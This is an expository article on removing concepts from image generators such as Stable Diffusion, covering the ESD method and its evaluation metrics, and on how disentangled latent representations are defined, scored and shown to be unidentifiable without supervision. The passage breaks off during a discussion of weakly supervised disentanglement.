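# Disentangled latent factors and the targeted removal of concepts from image generators

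## Image generators, concepts and what removing one means

An image generator is a neural network that produces new pictures resembling the ones it learned from. The most familiar kind today, the text-to-image model, takes a written description (the prompt) and returns a matching picture. A concept is anything a user can ask such a model to depict, such as an object, a painter's style, a particular person or a kind of scene. Developers train these models on very large collections of pictures from the web, so the models also learn concepts that their owners would rather not offer. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) lists copyrighted characters, distinctive artistic styles, public figures and unsafe content among these.

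Concept erasure means changing a trained image generator, or its computation at generation time, so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. This would be simple if the generator kept each concept in a separate internal variable, because an engineer could then switch off one variable without affecting the other concepts. Researchers call such a representation disentangled. Each factor (a property that varies across images, such as pose, age or the presence of an object) has its own variables, which encode nothing else. In an entangled representation, factors share variables, so changing one factor also changes another.

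### Latents

A latent is an internal variable that a generator uses to compute an image, either as the starting point or as an intermediate step. The set of all its possible values is called the latent space. The simplest examples are in two older kinds of generator.

The variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), consists of two networks. An encoder turns a picture x into a short list of numbers z (strictly, into a mean and a spread for each number), and a decoder turns z back into a picture. Training maximises

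E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is high when the decoder rebuilds the picture well. The second is a penalty that measures how far the encoder's distribution over z is from a fixed, simple one, usually a standard normal distribution in every coordinate. Because of this penalty, the trained model can generate new pictures without the encoder, by decoding a random z drawn from the simple distribution.

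The generative adversarial network, or GAN, has no encoder. In *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues trained two networks against each other. The generator maps a random vector z to an image, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real. They compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, with competition pushing both to improve. When they moved z in a straight line from one value to another, the generated handwritten digits changed shape along the way.

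So latents control what appears. But neither training objective contains a term for slant, pose or age, or anything that would give each property its own latent. A factor may end up in one latent or spread across all of them.

### From a prompt to a picture

Most current work on erasure concerns diffusion models, and much of it uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model with public code and weights. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced its design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. They first trained an autoencoder to compress pictures into much smaller grids of numbers. They then mixed random noise into these grids at varying strengths and trained a second network, a U-Net, to predict the noise. The training loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the prediction.

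Generating a picture runs this in reverse:

1. A text encoder turns the words of the prompt into vectors. Stable Diffusion uses the encoder from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions.
2. The program fills a grid with pure random noise.
3. The U-Net predicts the noise in the grid, given the text vectors, and the program removes some of it. This step repeats, typically 30 to 50 times in the experiments on erasure, and a picture gradually takes form.
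4. The decoder expands the finished grid into a full-size image.

The words act on the image in step 3, through layers that perform cross-attention. Each position in the grid supplies a query vector, and each word supplies a key vector and a value vector. The layer computes

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V,

where Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values and d is the length of a query. The product QKᵀ scores how well each position matches each word, the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and each position receives the correspondingly weighted mixture of values. For a prompt with a cat and a bird in it, *A-STAR* (2023) shows the weights for each word concentrating on the part of the picture where that animal appears. The match is a matter of degree, and *From Noise to Nuance* (2024) describes it as a soft alignment between words and image regions.

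One more device matters for what follows. At each step the program usually runs the U-Net twice, once with the prompt c and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = ε(x, t) + α · (ε(x, c, t) − ε(x, t)).

In this formula for classifier-free guidance, x is the noisy grid, t is the step and ε is the predicted noise. The part in brackets is the prompt's contribution, and α, often 7.5, sets its weight.

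A concept's private variable, if it has one, is harder to locate here than in a GAN. Each cell of the grid corresponds to a place in the image, so no cell stands for "horse". The text vectors and the activations, which are the vectors of numbers that the network's layers produce for a given input, are better candidates. A concept does not depend only on its word. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) generated two similar pictures of a car, only one of them from a prompt containing "car". The contribution of cross-attention depended on the word, but self-attention, in which positions in the image exchange information, helped to build the car in both.

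### Filtering, retraining and erasing

A filter works outside the generator, either refusing a prompt or checking the finished picture and withholding it. The first release of Stable Diffusion came with an output filter, which anyone running the public code could disable. Upman and colleagues note that prompt filters fail easily when the wording changes. Another approach is to retrain the generator without the offending data. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 GPU-hours, and the model still produced explicit images in tests by Gandikota and colleagues.

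Erasure applies machine unlearning, the removal of chosen knowledge from an already trained model, to image generators. Gandikota and colleagues point out that unlearning researchers have traditionally tried to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain examples, but nobody can list the examples that taught a model what nudity or a painter's style looks like.

Concept removal aims to stop an image generator from producing a target concept while preserving other concepts. In an example from *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026), "horse" is the target and "donkey" should be kept. Donkey is a neighbour, a different concept that should survive but is close to the target in meaning, looks or internal activations. *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses gun and camera as its example, and writes the aim as an optimisation problem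 in which the probability of target images is minimised for prompts that ask for them, on the condition that probabilities for harmless prompts stay roughly the same. Stating this condition doesn't show that any model reachable from the original satisfies it.

### Three families of method

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) sorts methods into three families. Fine-tuning trains the model further, adjusting its weights in many small steps until the word "horse" no longer produces a horse. Closed-form editing solves an equation once to calculate new weights, mainly for the cross-attention matrices that produce keys and values. Intervention during generation leaves the weights unchanged and alters the guidance, the text vectors or the activations. This last family takes little compute and is easy to reverse, but that ease is a weakness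 if the model is public, because a user can leave the intervention out.

These three families are enough for most purposes, but others classify the methods differently. Li and colleagues separate methods that use guidance from those that optimise attention. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025) sorts methods by optimisation strategy, the level of the model at which they act, and the scope of the concept.

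### Erased Stable Diffusion, step by step

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) is a fine-tuning method by Gandikota and colleagues that needs only the name of the concept to be removed, with no pictures. It is old for the field but remains a common baseline. For example, *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) compares against it.

The starting point is a wish about probabilities. Let P(x) be the original model's probability of producing image x, and P(c | x) the probability that x shows concept c. The edited model should produce x with probability proportional to

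P(x) / P(c | x)^η,

so that images which look like c become rarer, and more so as η grows. Taking logarithms, applying Bayes' rule to P(c | x) and looking at how the result changes with x gives an expression in two quantities the model already supplies, its noise predictions with and without the prompt. The edited model should therefore predict, whenever the prompt is c,

ε(x, t) − η · (ε(x, c, t) − ε(x, t)).

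This is classifier-free guidance with the sign reversed. Suppose that at one position the original model predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with "horse", a difference of 0.3. Ordinary guidance at strength 7.5 would raise the prediction to 2.45, while ESD with η = 1 trains the model to predict −0.1.

Training uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one free to change. At each step, the changing copy produces a partly denoised image from the prompt "horse". The frozen copy predicts the noise in that image twice, once with the word and once without it, and the formula above combines the two predictions into a training target. Training then adjusts the changing copy's weights to reduce the squared difference between its prediction for "horse" and the target. Gandikota and colleagues ran a thousand of these steps.

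The effect of erasing a concept depends heavily on which weights are changed. ESD-x adjusts only the cross-attention layers, so its effect depends mostly on the prompt naming the concept. ESD-u adjusts everything in the U-Net except cross-attention, and it also affects prompts that never name the concept. When the target was "Van Gogh", ESD-x left other painters' styles nearly untouched, whereas ESD-u also removed traces of Van Gogh from images in those styles. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* recommends ESD-x for styles and ESD-u for nudity, which must be removed whether or not the prompt mentions it.

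They also used ESD-u to remove ten object classes, one at a time, and had a standard image classifier check 500 pictures per class. On average, the classifier recognised the target in 78.2% of pictures before erasure and 12.6% after. For the nine classes meant to be kept, the figure fell from 78.2% to 63.2%. Results varied widely between classes. Removing "French horn" reduced that class to 0.4% but also reduced the others from 75.8% to 49.4%. "Church" fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, because the method sometimes removed the crosses but left the buildings.

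Raising η removes more of the target concept but also lowers accuracy on other concepts. In a test on nudity, η = 1 removed 83% of cases and lowered accuracy on ordinary objects by 7%, while η = 10 removed 92% and lowered accuracy by 34%.

The losses among the surviving classes have two possible explanations. One is that ESD's formula includes only the target, so nothing in it protects related concepts such as donkeys. *CRCE* (2025) criticises ESD for this neglect. If this is the cause, a more careful method would fix the problem. The other explanation is that horses and donkeys rely on the same parts of the model, in which case a more careful method would have limited benefit. ESD's results don't show which explanation is right.

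### Measuring removal and damage

The usual measures of concept removal come from *UnlearnCanvas* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that crosses 60 artistic styles with 20 kinds of object. A classifier checks the edited model's pictures. Unlearning accuracy is the share of pictures from prompts for the target in which the classifier does not detect the target. Retain accuracy is the share of pictures from other prompts in which it detects the requested style or object. The benchmark splits retain accuracy in two. If the target is "horse", in-domain retain accuracy covers the other objects and cross-domain retain accuracy covers the styles.

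Their scores for ESD show why one number won't do:

| What ESD removed | Unlearning accuracy | In-domain retain accuracy | Cross-domain retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Styles | 98.58% | 80.97% | 93.96% |
| Objects | 92.15% | 55.78% | 44.23% |

ESD has excellent scores in the first column for both tasks, but after it removed an object, fewer than half of the pictures that should have shown a given style still did. Recent papers often report a single average over all such scores, as *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) does. ESD's six scores average about 78%, which doesn't show which of them are low.

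Collateral damage is the loss or distortion of concepts that were meant to stay. For example, a model that has had "horse" removed may also draw misshapen donkeys, or none at all. Retain accuracy is a coarse measure of this damage. If a model is meant to keep 19 objects and loses only one, a close neighbour of the target, its in-domain retain accuracy falls by about five points. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, therefore test neighbours separately, for instance by checking whether a model can still draw a lion after losing "cat". They call this score sensitivity, and add another for synonyms such as "kitten", which should disappear along with the target.

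The opposite failure is leakage, in which the target still appears when the prompt does not name it. Wang and colleagues give the example of "a jockey at the racetrack", which can still produce a horse after that concept has been removed. A model may score near 100% on prompts containing "horse" and still leak.

Unlearning accuracy is a lenient measure. When the target is a horse, any picture without a recognisable horse counts as a success. Zhang and colleagues found that after ESD removed an object, prompts for it tended to produce pictures with no clear object, which the classifier labelled "Sea" or "Trees". *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) compares unlearned models with models that never saw the target style in training. When prompted for Van Gogh, the models that had never seen his style produced a consistent but wrong style, while the unlearned models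 produced inconsistent or neutral ones. High unlearning accuracy shows that the target has stopped appearing, but not that the model lacks the knowledge to produce it. Erased concepts can often be recovered, as the survey by Kim and Qi documents.

### The hope, as an argument

The hope that disentangled latents would make removal clean can now be put more exactly. One could remove a harmful concept and leave everything else as it was if four conditions held:

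1. The harmful concept corresponds to a factor.
2. The generator keeps that factor apart from the others, in latents that carry nothing else.
3. Somebody can find those latents.
4. Changing them changes nothing else.

The first assumption is easy to accept for a horse, which is either in the picture or not, but harder for content that is objectionable only as a combination of individually acceptable things. Such content may have no single variable to switch off.

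Wang and colleagues argue that all three families of method rely on the unstated assumptions that concepts are localised and that they can be suppressed separately. If the second assumption were false, any method would cause collateral damage. They also acknowledge that a concept could in principle be removed without harming the rest if its region of activation space overlapped with no other concept's.

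The third question is about people as much as models, because latents come without labels. Even a perfectly disentangled generator is of little use to an engineer who cannot tell what each latent represents. An engineer who finds only some of the latents for a concept should expect the concept to still appear in some images after removal.

The fourth differs from the second because separate storage does not guarantee separate effects. Later layers combine what earlier layers kept apart, and forcing a latent to an unusual value can put those layers in a state outside the range covered by training. Some side effects are also unavoidable, however well the concepts are separated. If a model can no longer draw horses at all, its picture of a jockey in mid-race has to change too.

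## What disentangled means and how it is measured

A concept can be removed cleanly only if the generator represents it in latents that represent nothing else. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of disentanglement precise enough to test whether a real model does this. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) start from the common intuition that changing one factor should change one part of the representation, but note that no formal version of it is generally accepted.

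### Three properties that can come apart

The intuitive idea of disentanglement combines several properties. A representation is modular if each latent carries information about at most one factor. It is complete if each factor is encoded in one latent, or at most a few. It is informative if someone could work out the value of every factor from the latents.

Terms vary between papers. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, use "disentanglement" to mean only modularity. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, use the term "modularity" but call completeness "compactness" and informativeness "explicitness".

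Modularity has a neat mathematical form. Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *Enriching Disentanglement*, consider the function m that leads from the factors, by way of an image, to the latents. With two factors and two latents, m is modular if it splits into two separate functions:

m(y₁, y₂) = (m₁(y₁), m₂(y₂)).

Let y₁ be 1 if the picture contains a horse, and y₂ be 1 if it contains a donkey. Suppose an encoder gives the code (1, 2) to a picture with neither animal, (3, 4) to one with only a donkey, (5, 6) to one with only a horse and (7, 8) to one with both. This code is perfectly informative, because each of the four cases gets a different pair of values. But it is not modular, because the first latent takes the values 1, 3, 5 and 7 and so changes whenever either animal is added or removed.

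These properties affect different ways removal can fail. Collateral damage depends on modularity, since holding a "horse" latent constant would also affect donkeys if the latent encodes both. Leakage depends on completeness, because if several latents encode "horse", an engineer may find only some of them. Leakage is easier to fix than collateral damage, since the engineer can keep looking for the remaining latents, but finding more won't help if they encode both animals. And if nobody can tell from the latents whether a picture contains a horse, the engineer has no latent to switch off.

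Researchers disagree about whether completeness is desirable. A single latent can represent an angle, but its value jumps from 2π back to 0 after a full turn, even though the image hardly changes. Two latents holding the sine and cosine avoid this jump. For reasons like this, Carbonneau and colleagues consider completeness less important than modularity in many practical settings.

### Statistical independence

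People sometimes treat disentangled latents and statistically independent latents as the same thing. The usual measure of dependence is the total correlation, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, write as

KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)).

Here q(z) is the joint distribution of all the latents over the data, and q(zⱼ) is the distribution of latent j on its own. The total correlation is zero exactly when the latents are independent.

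Independent latents need not be modular. Let h and d be two independent factors, each with a standard normal distribution, and let a = (h + d)/√2 and b = (h − d)/√2. Then a and b are independent standard normal variables as well, so the total correlation is zero for either pair, yet a and b each mix both factors. (The impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues extends this difficulty far beyond normal distributions.)

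Modular latents need not be independent. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of a collection of fruit pictures, in which type and colour are different concepts but are correlated, because most bananas are yellow. A model that gave each concept its own latent would therefore have correlated latents.

The experimental results are also mixed. Chen and colleagues admitted that there had been no strong evidence linking independence to disentanglement, but found that in models trained with their own method, low total correlation went with a high disentanglement score. Training usually penalises dependence among values sampled from the encoder's distributions, not among the means of those distributions, which researchers normally use as the representation. Locatello and colleagues looked at a wider set of methods and found that a stronger penalty generally made the sampled values less dependent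 but the means more dependent.

### A definition from symmetry

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, replace the loose notion of a factor with that of a transformation. Their example is a small grid containing one object, which can move sideways, move up and down, and change colour along a circular scale. An object that leaves the grid on one side comes back on the other. Moving it sideways alters neither its height nor its colour, so the possible changes fall into three separate groups. (A group, in mathematics, is a set of reversible operations that one can perform in sequence.)

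More formally, a group G = G₁ × … × Gₙ acts on the states of a world, and a function f takes each state w to its latents. The representation is disentangled with respect to this decomposition of G if

g · f(w) = f(g · w) for every transformation g and state w,

and if the latent space divides into subspaces Z₁, …, Zₙ such that only Gᵢ changes Zᵢ. The equation requires that every change in the world have a matching change in the latent space. The division into subspaces amounts to modularity, but for groups of latents rather than single ones.

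A subspace may have any number of dimensions and its axes may point anywhere, so the definition does not require completeness. Some separations are impossible. For example, 3D rotation does not split into three independent parts and has to occupy one subspace, because turning an object 90° about one axis and then 90° about another gives a different result from the same turns in the opposite order.

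Disentanglement also depends on the chosen decomposition into factors. Higgins and colleagues point out that a representation with one subspace for position and one for colour is disentangled if position counts as a single factor, but entangled if horizontal and vertical position count separately. This matters a lot for concept removal, because a generator with a single subspace for horses and donkeys would be disentangled for someone willing to remove both, but useless to someone who wants to remove only horses.

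The symmetry-based definition fits changes of pose or colour better than the addition or removal of an object. It treats changes as group operations, which are reversible, but a picture from which a horse has been removed doesn't determine which horse to put back. *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) builds on a stricter version in which every transformation acts linearly on the latents. Most disentanglement scores in use start from a fixed list of factors rather than from transformations.

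### How the main scores work

The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores, named after two kinds of variational autoencoder, both require images in which one factor stays fixed while the others vary. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the 2019 study, describes the steps. For the BetaVAE score, the experimenter picks a factor such as pose and draws pairs of images with the same pose. The absolute difference between the two codes, averaged over 64 pairs, gives one number per latent. A linear classifier then predicts from these numbers which factor stayed fixed, and its accuracy is the score. The prediction is easy in a modular representation, because the latents for pose show no difference when pose is fixed.

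FactorVAE uses a batch of images that share one factor value. It divides each latent's variance in the batch by that latent's variance over the whole data set and picks the latent with the smallest ratio. A majority vote over many batches assigns each latent to a factor, and the score is again the accuracy, here of predicting the shared factor from the chosen latent.

SAP and MIG need no such batches. For each factor, SAP measures how well every latent on its own predicts the factor, and takes the gap between the best latent and the runner-up. MIG, the mutual information gap that Chen and colleagues introduced, does the same with mutual information I(z; v), the amount by which knowing z reduces the uncertainty about v:

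MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(z₍₁₎; vₖ) − I(z₍₂₎; vₖ)] / H(vₖ).

K is the number of factors, z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎ are the latents with the highest and second-highest mutual information with factor vₖ, and H(vₖ) is the total uncertainty about that factor. If half the pictures contain a horse, H is 1 bit. If the best latent supplies 0.9 bits about whether a horse is present and the next best supplies 0.2, the gap is 0.7.

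DCI, the framework of Eastwood and Williams, gives each of the three properties its own number. They train a predictor for every factor, using all the latents as input, and record the importance Rᵢⱼ of latent i for predicting factor j. Dividing each latent's importances by their sum gives Pᵢⱼ, the share of latent i's importance that belongs to factor j. The disentanglement score of latent i is

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ,

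which is 1 if the latent matters for a single factor and 0 if it matters equally for all K. The overall score is Σᵢ ρᵢDᵢ, where the weight ρᵢ is latent i's share of all the importance in the table, so that unused latents hardly count. Completeness works the other way round. With L latents, and Qᵢⱼ as the share of factor j's importance that belongs to latent i,

Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Qᵢⱼ log_L Qᵢⱼ.

Informativeness is the predictor's error, so lower is better.

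### Disagreement between scores

MIG and SAP both measure completeness, because each uses the gap between latents for a given factor. Locatello and colleagues stress that neither penalises a latent for carrying several factors. For example, a latent could have four values, one each for no animal, a donkey, a horse and both. If no other latent carries information about the animals, MIG for "horse" is 1, the maximum, even though holding this latent at any value would also fix whether a donkey appears.

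MIG can also be low when each latent encodes only one factor. Carbonneau and colleagues built a code that gave each angle its own two latents, one for its sine and one for its cosine. The code scored 0.0 on MIG, but DCI with a random forest predictor gave it 1.0 for modularity and 0.7 for completeness. Freezing both latents for one angle would leave the other angles unchanged. MIG can therefore overestimate or underestimate how much removing one factor would affect the others.

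BetaVAE has a different weakness, in that it can fail to detect latents that mix factors. When Carbonneau and colleagues mixed the factors so that each latent carried two of them in equal parts, BetaVAE still gave a perfect score, because every factor had its own distinctive pair of latents and the classifier could identify it from that pair. Some of the other scores fell to zero at this point, so unlike DCI, they could not distinguish a latent that carries two factors from one that carries them all.

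The scores agree better on trained models than these constructed cases might suggest, but not well enough to be interchangeable. In the 2020 study, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 14,000 models on eight data sets. Most scores ranked the models similarly on dSprites, a collection of simple synthetic shapes, and on two of its variants. The main exception was Modularity, which uses mutual information to check whether each latent depends on only one factor. Agreement was mild on the other data sets. They also show two models that look about equally disentangled. One has a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.77, and the other has 0.33 and 0.94, so MIG ranks the first model higher and DCI disentanglement ranks the second higher.

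The choice of score affects which training settings and models rank highest. Locatello and colleagues selected training settings by their score and then tested them on a new training run. When they evaluated the result with the same score on the same data set, the selected settings did at least as well as random ones 81.9% of the time. When they used a different score for the evaluation, this fell to 62.1%. Carbonneau and colleagues ranked 36 β-VAEs (variational autoencoders with a reweighted penalty term) by each score and found that many pairs of rankings agreed only weakly, while some were negatively correlated.

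Part of the disagreement comes from how the scores estimate the relationship between latents and factors. Changing the estimation method can change how the models rank, even if the formula applied afterwards stays the same. Locatello and colleagues recommend the DCI formula, ideally with two different estimates of importance. DCI also seems the best choice for questions about removal, because it is the only one of the five main scores that gives separate values for modularity and completeness.

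### The target's own score

Even a good score can mislead if it is an average. Take a model with ten latents and ten factors. Eight latents are pure, each carrying one factor. "Horse" and "donkey" share the remaining two equally, as h and d share a and b in the earlier example. Each shared latent has P = ½ for the horse and ½ for the donkey, so its disentanglement score is

1 − log 2 / log 10 ≈ 0.70.

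All ten latents carry the same weight here, and the overall score is (8 × 1 + 2 × 0.70)/10 ≈ 0.94. That would count as excellent for a trained model, and yet switching off either of the horse's latents, or both, also alters the donkeys. The other scores give similar pictures:

| Score | Average over the model | "Horse" alone |
|---|---|---|
| DCI disentanglement | 0.94 | 0.70 for each of its latents |
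| DCI completeness | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| MIG | 0.80 | 0 |
| SAP | 0.80 | 0 |
| BetaVAE and FactorVAE | about 0.90 | a guess between horse and donkey |

For removal, the number that matters is the one for the target. The average mostly describes concepts that nobody is trying to remove.

The problem gets worse as models grow. With a hundred latents and a hundred factors, two of which still share two latents equally, the average score is about 0.997. The score of each shared latent also rises, from 0.70 to 0.85, because it is measured against a latent that mixes all hundred factors, but the horse and the donkey are exactly as entangled as before. Looking at the importances themselves is safer, because they show that the donkey accounts for half the importance in each shared latent.

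Eastwood and Williams trained a β-VAE on pictures of a teapot that varied in horizontal viewing angle, vertical viewing angle, and the amounts of red, green and blue. Measured with a random forest, the model's ten latents had an overall disentanglement score of 0.90, but three of them scored only 0.63, 0.64 and 0.69. With five factors, a latent shared equally by two would score 0.57. Completeness was even more uneven, averaging 0.76, with 0.97 for blue and 0.28 for the horizontal viewing angle. An engineer could probably find one main latent for blue and need no others, but would need several for the horizontal viewing angle.

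In the ten-latent example, h = (a + b)/√2, so an engineer who knew how the factors were mixed could, in principle, change the horse alone by moving both latents together. The definition of Higgins and colleagues allows for this because it doesn't require subspaces to line up with individual latents, but it doesn't raise the DCI score. The engineer would have to find a direction in latent space rather than a single latent, and the mixing would have to be simple enough for such a direction to exist.

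### Known factors and labels

All of these scores can be computed only when the factors are known. Locatello and colleagues note that each requires either a large number of labels or, for BetaVAE and FactorVAE, control over the process that produces the images. The scores were fairly stable between runs with 10,000 labelled examples, but much less stable with 100. This is why the research relies heavily on synthetic images. Chen and colleagues, for example, could list the size, rotation and two position coordinates of every shape in dSprites. Eastwood and Williams state that their framework is limited to synthetic data whose factors are recoverable.

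Newer work has not removed the requirement. *LatentVerse*, a 2026 framework for analysing multimodal representations, still reports DCI, MIG, SAP and total correlation. *GDLAM* (2026), on robot control, scores its model against seven factors chosen in advance, six for the movement of the arm's end and one for the gripper. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) finds that several disentanglement scores fail, in some cases, to reflect the property they are meant to measure.

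Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested this systematically with codes they constructed by hand, so the right answer was known. Two of their results bear directly on image generators. When one factor was a function of another, DCI disentanglement dipped even for a code that gave every factor its own latent. Concepts in photographs are rarely linked so tightly, but they are correlated, as horses are with saddles and grass. The score also rose from about 0.42 to about 0.80 for a code that thoroughly mixed five factors when the number of latents grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors, although the factors were no better separated.

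These scores were made for conditions very different from those of a text-to-image model. Nobody has a complete list of such a model's factors, since users can ask for anything they can describe. DCI scores do exist for StyleGAN, a GAN whose images vary in fewer ways. The labels in UnlearnCanvas would be enough to calculate a score for its own styles and objects, but a diffusion model's text vectors and activations run to thousands of numbers, and Joshi and colleagues found the score inflated in that situation. DCI also becomes harder to calculate. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) points out that the DCI predictor has to take in all the latents at once and is very sensitive to settings such as the depth of its decision trees. The paper proposes scores that compare one latent with one factor at a time, but these also need known factors.

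A latent can also predict a concept without controlling it. DCI measures how useful a latent is for predicting horses, and a latent for grass may be quite useful if horses usually stand on grass. Switching that latent off would remove the grass and leave the horse. To learn what a latent does, the engineer has to change it and look at the resulting pictures.

The incomplete list of factors is probably the most serious limitation, because it hides the damage that an engineer would want to foresee. If a latent carries both "horse" and "zebra" but nobody labelled the zebras, it will score as a pure horse latent. Erasure researchers can partly avoid this problem by measuring the target directly, for instance with an overlap coefficient, which is the fraction of the target's region of activation space that other concepts also occupy. However, they still have to choose which other concepts to include.

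## Why images alone do not reveal the factors

An engineer can switch off the latent for "horse" only after someone has found it. Ideally, a model trained on enough pictures would learn separate latents for horses, donkeys and lighting without any labels, which is called unsupervised learning. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that no unsupervised method can do this for every kind of data, however many pictures it has.

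### The impossibility theorem

The theorem assumes that each picture arises in two steps. First, chance fixes the values z of two or more continuous factors, which are independent of each other, so that p(z) = ∏ᵢ p(zᵢ). Then a generator turns z into a picture. Under these assumptions there are infinitely many invertible functions f with two properties:

- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
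- Every coordinate of f(z) depends on every factor (formally, ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j).

A second generator could receive f(z) as its latents, reverse f to recover z, and then run the first generator. It would produce the same pictures with the same probabilities, but each of its latents would mix all the factors. A learner that has only the pictures can't tell which generator made them, and any representation it learns that separates the latents of one generator will mix those of the other.

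Adding more images does not help reveal the factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, contrast this with supervised learning, where even a simple nearest-neighbour classifier finds the right answer given unlimited data.

The proof builds f explicitly:

1. Pass each factor through its own cumulative distribution function F, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
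2. Pass each result through the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ, which makes it standard normal.
3. Multiply the whole vector by an orthogonal matrix A (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

In symbols, f(z) = F⁻¹(Φ(A · Φ⁻¹(F(z)))). Only step 3, the multiplication by A, mixes the factors. It does not change the distribution because independent standard normal variables form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. Infinitely many matrices A are suitable, so there are infinitely many functions f.

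The simplest case is the pair of normal factors from the previous section, with h for the horse and d for the donkey. Steps 1 and 2 change nothing here, and a 45° turn (with one axis flipped) gives a = (h + d)/√2 and b = (h − d)/√2. Suppose a picture has h = 1 and d = 0, so that a and b are both about 0.71. An engineer who believes a is the horse latent sets it to 0 and leaves b alone. Since h = (a + b)/√2 and d = (a − b)/√2, the new picture has h = 0.5 and d = −0.5, so the edit removes only half of the horse and also changes the donkey.

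The same problem arises when the factors don't form a round cloud. Suppose h and d are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. We can convert each to a standard normal variable, apply the same matrix, and convert the results back. This takes the point (0.9, 0.5) to about (0.82, 0.82), and over the whole data set the new pair is again uniform and independent.

The theorem covers only continuous, independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. The same problem can arise with yes-or-no factors, such as whether a horse is present. If horses and donkeys each appear in half of the pictures, independently, then "exactly one of the two animals is present" is also true of half the pictures and is independent of whether a donkey is present. A model could store that factor instead of "a horse is present". Setting it to "no" would then remove the horse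 from pictures with only a horse and add a horse to pictures with only a donkey.

The theorem leaves open the possibility that real generators have structure a learner could exploit. A method may have an inductive bias, a preference for some solutions over others that comes from its design rather than the data. If this preference happens to fit how the images arose, the method may still find the right factors.

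### Twelve thousand models

To find out whether existing biases are good enough, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets. They compared six kinds of variational autoencoder, each with an extra term in the usual objective to encourage separate latents. The β-VAE gives the usual penalty more weight, and AnnealedVAE gradually relaxes a limit on the information in the latents during training. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise total correlation, and two versions of DIP-VAE push the covariances between latents towards zero. For each method, they tested six strengths of the extra term, with 50 random seeds per strength. All models used the same network design and ten latents.

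On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. On Cars3D, a set of car images, a good seed was often enough for a run at a poor strength to outscore one at a better strength.

This would matter less if someone could train 50 models and recognise the best. Locatello and colleagues tested measures that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, the size of the penalty and the total correlation of the latents, but found no consistent link between any of them and the disentanglement scores. They also tried choosing settings on a labelled data set and carrying them over to another. When they used the same score on both data sets, the chosen settings did at least as well as random ones 59.3% of the time. When the score also differed, this fell to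 54.9%, barely better than chance. Even with good settings, an unlucky random seed can still produce a poorly disentangled model.

The experiments used small models and simple images, and a wider search might have found a more reliable method. But the conditions were also unusually favourable, because the standard data sets have only a few factors, which vary independently by design. Photographs from the web have many more factors, and these often vary together.

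### Information beyond single pictures

A model is identifiable if all versions of it that fit the data have the same latents, apart from their order and a separate invertible rescaling of each one. According to the review *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025), the way to make a model identifiable is to restrict the permitted generators, latent distributions, or both. Many successful restrictions depend on observing something besides the images.

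Labels are the most direct help in identifying the factors. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) distinguishes between full labels for a few pictures and weaker information about all of them. Someone must list the factors before any picture can be fully labeled.

Pairs of pictures need no such list. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, consider pairs in which k factors differ and the rest are the same, as in two nearby frames of a video. They prove that any model matching the distribution of such pairs is disentangled, provided that

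- the factors are continuous and independent,
- the generator is smooth and invertible,
- k is known, though not which factors changed, and
- the shared factors vary enough from pair to pair that, for each factor, two pairs can have that one alone as their common shared factor.

The rotated latents show why this works. Suppose two pictures both have d = 0, while h is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Only h changes, but a and b both go from 0.71 to 0. A model built on a and b can't reproduce pairs in which exactly one latent changes.

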